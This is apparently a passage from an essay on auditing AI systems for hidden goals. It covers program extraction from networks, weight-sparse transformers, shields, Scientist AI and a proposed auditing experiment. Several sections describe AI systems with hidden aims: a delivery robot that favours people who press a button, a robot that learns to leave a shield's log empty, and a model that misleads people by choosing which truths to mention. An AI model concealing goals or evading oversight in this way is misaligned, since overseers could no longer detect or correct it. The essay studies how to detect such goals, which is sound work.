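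*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) later tested a wider range of agents on about 30 altered versions of 17 games. Most of the changes made the game easier, such as stopping all the cars on a road that the player's chicken has to cross. Every kind of agent did worse on the altered games, whereas people adapted far better. The concept-based agents lost the least performance, about 20 percent, but one ordinary neural agent still scored above expert humans on average. Named concepts may make shortcuts less damaging, but they don't prevent an agent from learning them.

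### Turning a trained network into code

Converting a network into a tree is one way to make it readable. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to convert networks into short Python programs using an automatic method called MIPS.

Their networks read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as a memory. MIPS looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and then searches for a pattern in the memory. Suppose one of the numbers only ever takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are

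1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2

and the network is probably storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once MIPS has translated the memory into whole numbers or bits, it lists how each new item changes them and looks for a short formula that fits the list.

For binary addition, this produced the method children learn at school, which adds one column at a time and carries the 1. The team then used a program checker to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones the network had never processed.

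MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The team had kept only tasks that a network could learn perfectly, so in the other 30, MIPS failed to recover the program from a network that did the task perfectly. Sometimes noise put the wrong whole number into a few entries. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored quantities that vary continuously, while MIPS is designed for separate values. All the networks were tiny. The largest memory for any task was 81 numbers, and 16 tasks needed only one.

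Even a correct program may not be readable. One network had learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the step that simplifies the weights, MIPS produced a program whose variables start at values like 198 and 483 and combine in ways from which a reader couldn't work out the task. An auditor with only that program would be little better off than with the original weights. With the simplifying step, MIPS produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

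It also matters whether people then use the program or the network. MIPS tests its programs on examples, so it could miss behaviour that a network shows only on very rare inputs. Switching to the program would remove that behaviour, but if people keep the network and use the program only to describe it, the behaviour remains and the description omits it. Delfosse and colleagues avoided this problem by using the tree, rather than the network, to play.

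### Networks with few connections

Another approach keeps the neural network but makes it easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

Researchers at OpenAI chose 20 simple tasks and removed every part of a model that a task did not need. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that record to the end of the text.

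Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers worked out that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out a closing bracket, and when they tried it, the model did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers had predicted what the whole model would do in an untried case by reading its parts, which XCON's maintainers often could not do.

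The main disadvantage of these models is the computing they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also think such models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones, and had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both problems.

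A milder restriction may have smaller drawbacks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that limits how many neurons in a block can be active at once, rather than how many connections they have. It reports that making layers moderately wider can compensate for even extreme sparsity of this kind.

Most of a sparse model is still unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe single weights. They set a weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, for example near words like "called" and "shouted". They then switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. A good rule restores nearly all the lost performance, even on new text, while the opposite rule restores almost none.

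By their strictest measure, the researchers found good rules for 15.0 percent of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 9.6 percent in another, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. That is a large improvement, but at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still lack a good rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, which an auditor would want to know.

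A readable circuit can still misrepresent how the model works. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but shows that the procedure for removing unneeded parts can create a circuit the model never used. In one test, the procedure had to find a circuit that continued a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model would have learned this from ordinary text, but the procedure found a circuit that was right more than 95 percent of the time. It used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for a circuit that chose between "he" and "she".

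Another test used sentences about two people, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the person named first. The procedure, which finds circuits by removing parts of the model, used only sentences about a man and a woman. Many of the circuits it found picked the opposite of the second person's sex, so they failed completely when both people were the same sex, while the full model got 81 percent of those sentences right. The post attributes the failures to the removal procedure and leaves open whether sparse training would look as good with a better one.

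All this work starts from a chosen task, and an auditor who doesn't know the hidden goal cannot choose the task that would reveal it. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking. This would take less work than explaining the whole model. It would help most if the hidden goal affected the ordinary model's behaviour within that range.

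### Blocking an action without finding the goal

Engineers can use explicit rules to restrict a neural system without understanding how the system works. A shield is a program that checks each action a system proposes and rejects or repairs any that would break a written rule. Marra and colleagues contrast shields with penalties during training, which discourage violations but still allow the system to break a rule if it gains enough reward elsewhere. A shield's guarantee, like a proof about a BDI agent, depends on assumptions about what the system perceives and how its surroundings behave.

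A shield could keep the delivery robot out of the server room whatever its reasons for going there. It would not stop the robot from giving priority to people who press the button, because each individual delivery is allowed. An engineer could add a rule about the order of deliveries, but would have to suspect the problem first.

The shield's log might raise that suspicion. If the robot had proposed entering the server room forty times in a week, somebody ought to find out why. But engineers can also use a shield to prevent accidents during training. A robot trained that way may learn not to propose actions the shield rejects, and its log would then be empty whether or not it still had a goal that entering the server room would serve.

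When people can state exactly which actions are unacceptable, a shield may protect them better than a search for hidden goals, since it works even if the search fails. They still need to search for goals because a shield doesn't block harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid.

Guaranteed safe AI, a framework that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea to much more capable systems. It has a model of how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions meet the specification according to the model, or at least bounds the risk that they don't. The AI can stay unreadable, but a hidden goal could still cause any harm that the model or the specification failed to cover.

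### Proposals for more readable AI

In their 2023 paper on Cyc, Lenat and Marcus suggested joining Cyc to a language model. The language model could propose new statements for Cyc, and Cyc could check the language model's answers and supply step-by-step arguments for them. This would help readers judge whether an answer is true. It would help less in finding a hidden goal, because an argument that Cyc finds afterwards explains why the answer may be right, not why the language model gave it. A model with a hidden goal could also mislead people by choosing which true things to mention.

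Steven Byrnes proposed using Cyc as a dictionary for interpretability tools. Ordinary words are ambiguous, but Cyc has a separate term for each meaning. If a tool linked part of a network to Cyc's term for a screen door, researchers could check the link by testing whether the network agreed with Cyc's other statements about screen doors, such as that air passes through them. This is a sensible way to test whether a label is grounded, but it would give an auditor a list of the network's concepts, not its goals. In January 2026, Byrnes added a note that the proposal was badly outdated in several respects.

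Other researchers hope to build systems that have no goals to hide. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads work on Scientist AI, a system meant to predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit behind the project, compares the system to a scientific theory, which describes how the world is, not how it ought to be. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for the design in July.

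If the argument holds for a real trained system, it would do more for safety than a readable list of goals. The critical essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives practical and theoretical reasons to doubt that the proposed method would work. It also argues that Bengio has not thought through what would follow if it did, and that Scientist AI would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as an AI that acts. This could happen if a company asked the predictor which of a thousand plans would earn the most money and always carried out the winner, because the company and the predictor together would then behave like an agent. The goal would at least be written in the company's question, but the plan might have harmful effects that nobody asked about.

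In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis proposes producing a readable model of the world automatically, by compressing a large and varied collection of data into the shortest possible description in a language people understand, such as Python. The shortest description would contain no repetition, so it would define each general idea once and build on it, much as people understand a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells. He expects the result to contain no opaque neural networks, because specifying every weight separately would make the description too long.

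Ruthenis agrees with the objection that symbolic learning has a poor record, but he blames the difficulty of searching through possible sets of symbols. He doesn't require his process to learn that way, as long as its output is symbolic. Another objection is that any advanced model of the world must be a mess. He replies that people can interpret their own models. MYCIN's physicians are some evidence against this, since they often could not explain rules they believed and followed. Ruthenis allows that people may reach some of their knowledge only by intuition, but he considers their models symbolic enough.

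Ruthenis does not expect the output to be easy to read, and compares reading it to understanding a vast and complex codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. XCON's maintainers struggled with 6,200 rules, even though they already knew the computers the rules described. Ruthenis also expects some difficulty because the shortest program for a job is often not the clearest.

In an undated update on Manifund, a website where people fund research projects, Ruthenis says he is still on the first of the project's five steps, which is to define mathematically what a well-structured model of the world is. He gives himself a 50 percent chance of having the theory he needs within 2027 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2028. He thinks two later steps could fail: proving that the compression process, which would itself be powerful enough to be dangerous, would do nothing except produce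 the model, and finding a way to run it in a reasonable time. Another researcher, writing on Manifund, found the idea of a fully interpretable model with no goals appealing but was a bit more sceptical of theoretical work than of experiments.

Like Wikidata, a model of this kind would contain facts about the world but not the aims of a system that used it.

### A fair comparison

None of this work tests directly whether auditors find hidden goals more often in hybrids than in neural networks. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave hidden behaviours only to language models. The people who found the fault shared by the Pong agents had built those agents themselves, and nobody knows how many other faults they missed.

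A direct test could use the thank-you robot. Researchers would train a hybrid and a purely neural version in the same simulated office, with the same reward for button presses. They should let training determine where in the system the aim ends up, because if they chose the part themselves, they could make the hybrid as easy or as hard to audit as they liked. They would also need to produce the aim in several ways, since Szablewski and colleagues' results depended heavily on how the model had acquired its quirk.

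The two versions would have to deliver parcels equally well and favour the people who press the button equally strongly. Otherwise the hybrid might seem easier to audit only because it was a simpler machine or because its favouritism was more obvious. Each auditor would get the same amount of time and the best tools for the design they were auditing. For the neural version, these should include white-box tools at least as good as those in AuditBench, since an importance map alone would be a weak baseline.

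Some robots of each kind should have no hidden aim, and the auditors should not know which. The auditors would almost certainly notice whether a robot was a hybrid, but the researchers could assign auditors to robots at random. An auditor would succeed if their description of the aim let someone else predict what the robot would do on new mornings, so "it has a bias of some kind" would be too vague. Zhong and colleagues scored guesses about their decision rules in a similar way.

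False alarms matter as much as successes. Suppose auditors catch 70 percent of the hybrids with a hidden aim but also suspect 30 percent of those without one, perhaps because a readable system has more odd-looking details to worry about. With neural robots, suppose they catch only 50 percent but wrongly suspect just 5 percent. If one robot in ten has a hidden aim, then in a thousand audits of each kind, auditors would catch 70 hybrids and wrongly suspect 270, compared with 50 neural robots caught and 45 wrongly suspected.

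| | Aims found | Aims missed | False alarms | Chance that a suspected robot has an aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 70 | 30 | 270 | 21% |
| Neural | 50 | 50 | 45 | 53% |

An inspector who can investigate every alarm would prefer the hybrid results, but one who has time for only a few might prefer the neural results.

The experiment would need about 93 robots of each kind, all with hidden aims and each audited once. That would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 70 percent at the usual significance level.

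The experiment would also be worth running in two versions. In one, the record of who presses the button would be a named input to the hybrid, so an auditor could edit it and watch the scores change. In the other, training would reward something the hybrid has no symbol for, such as passing close to a particular window. If auditors did better with hybrids only in the first version, the advantage would depend on the designers having named what the robot learned to pursue.
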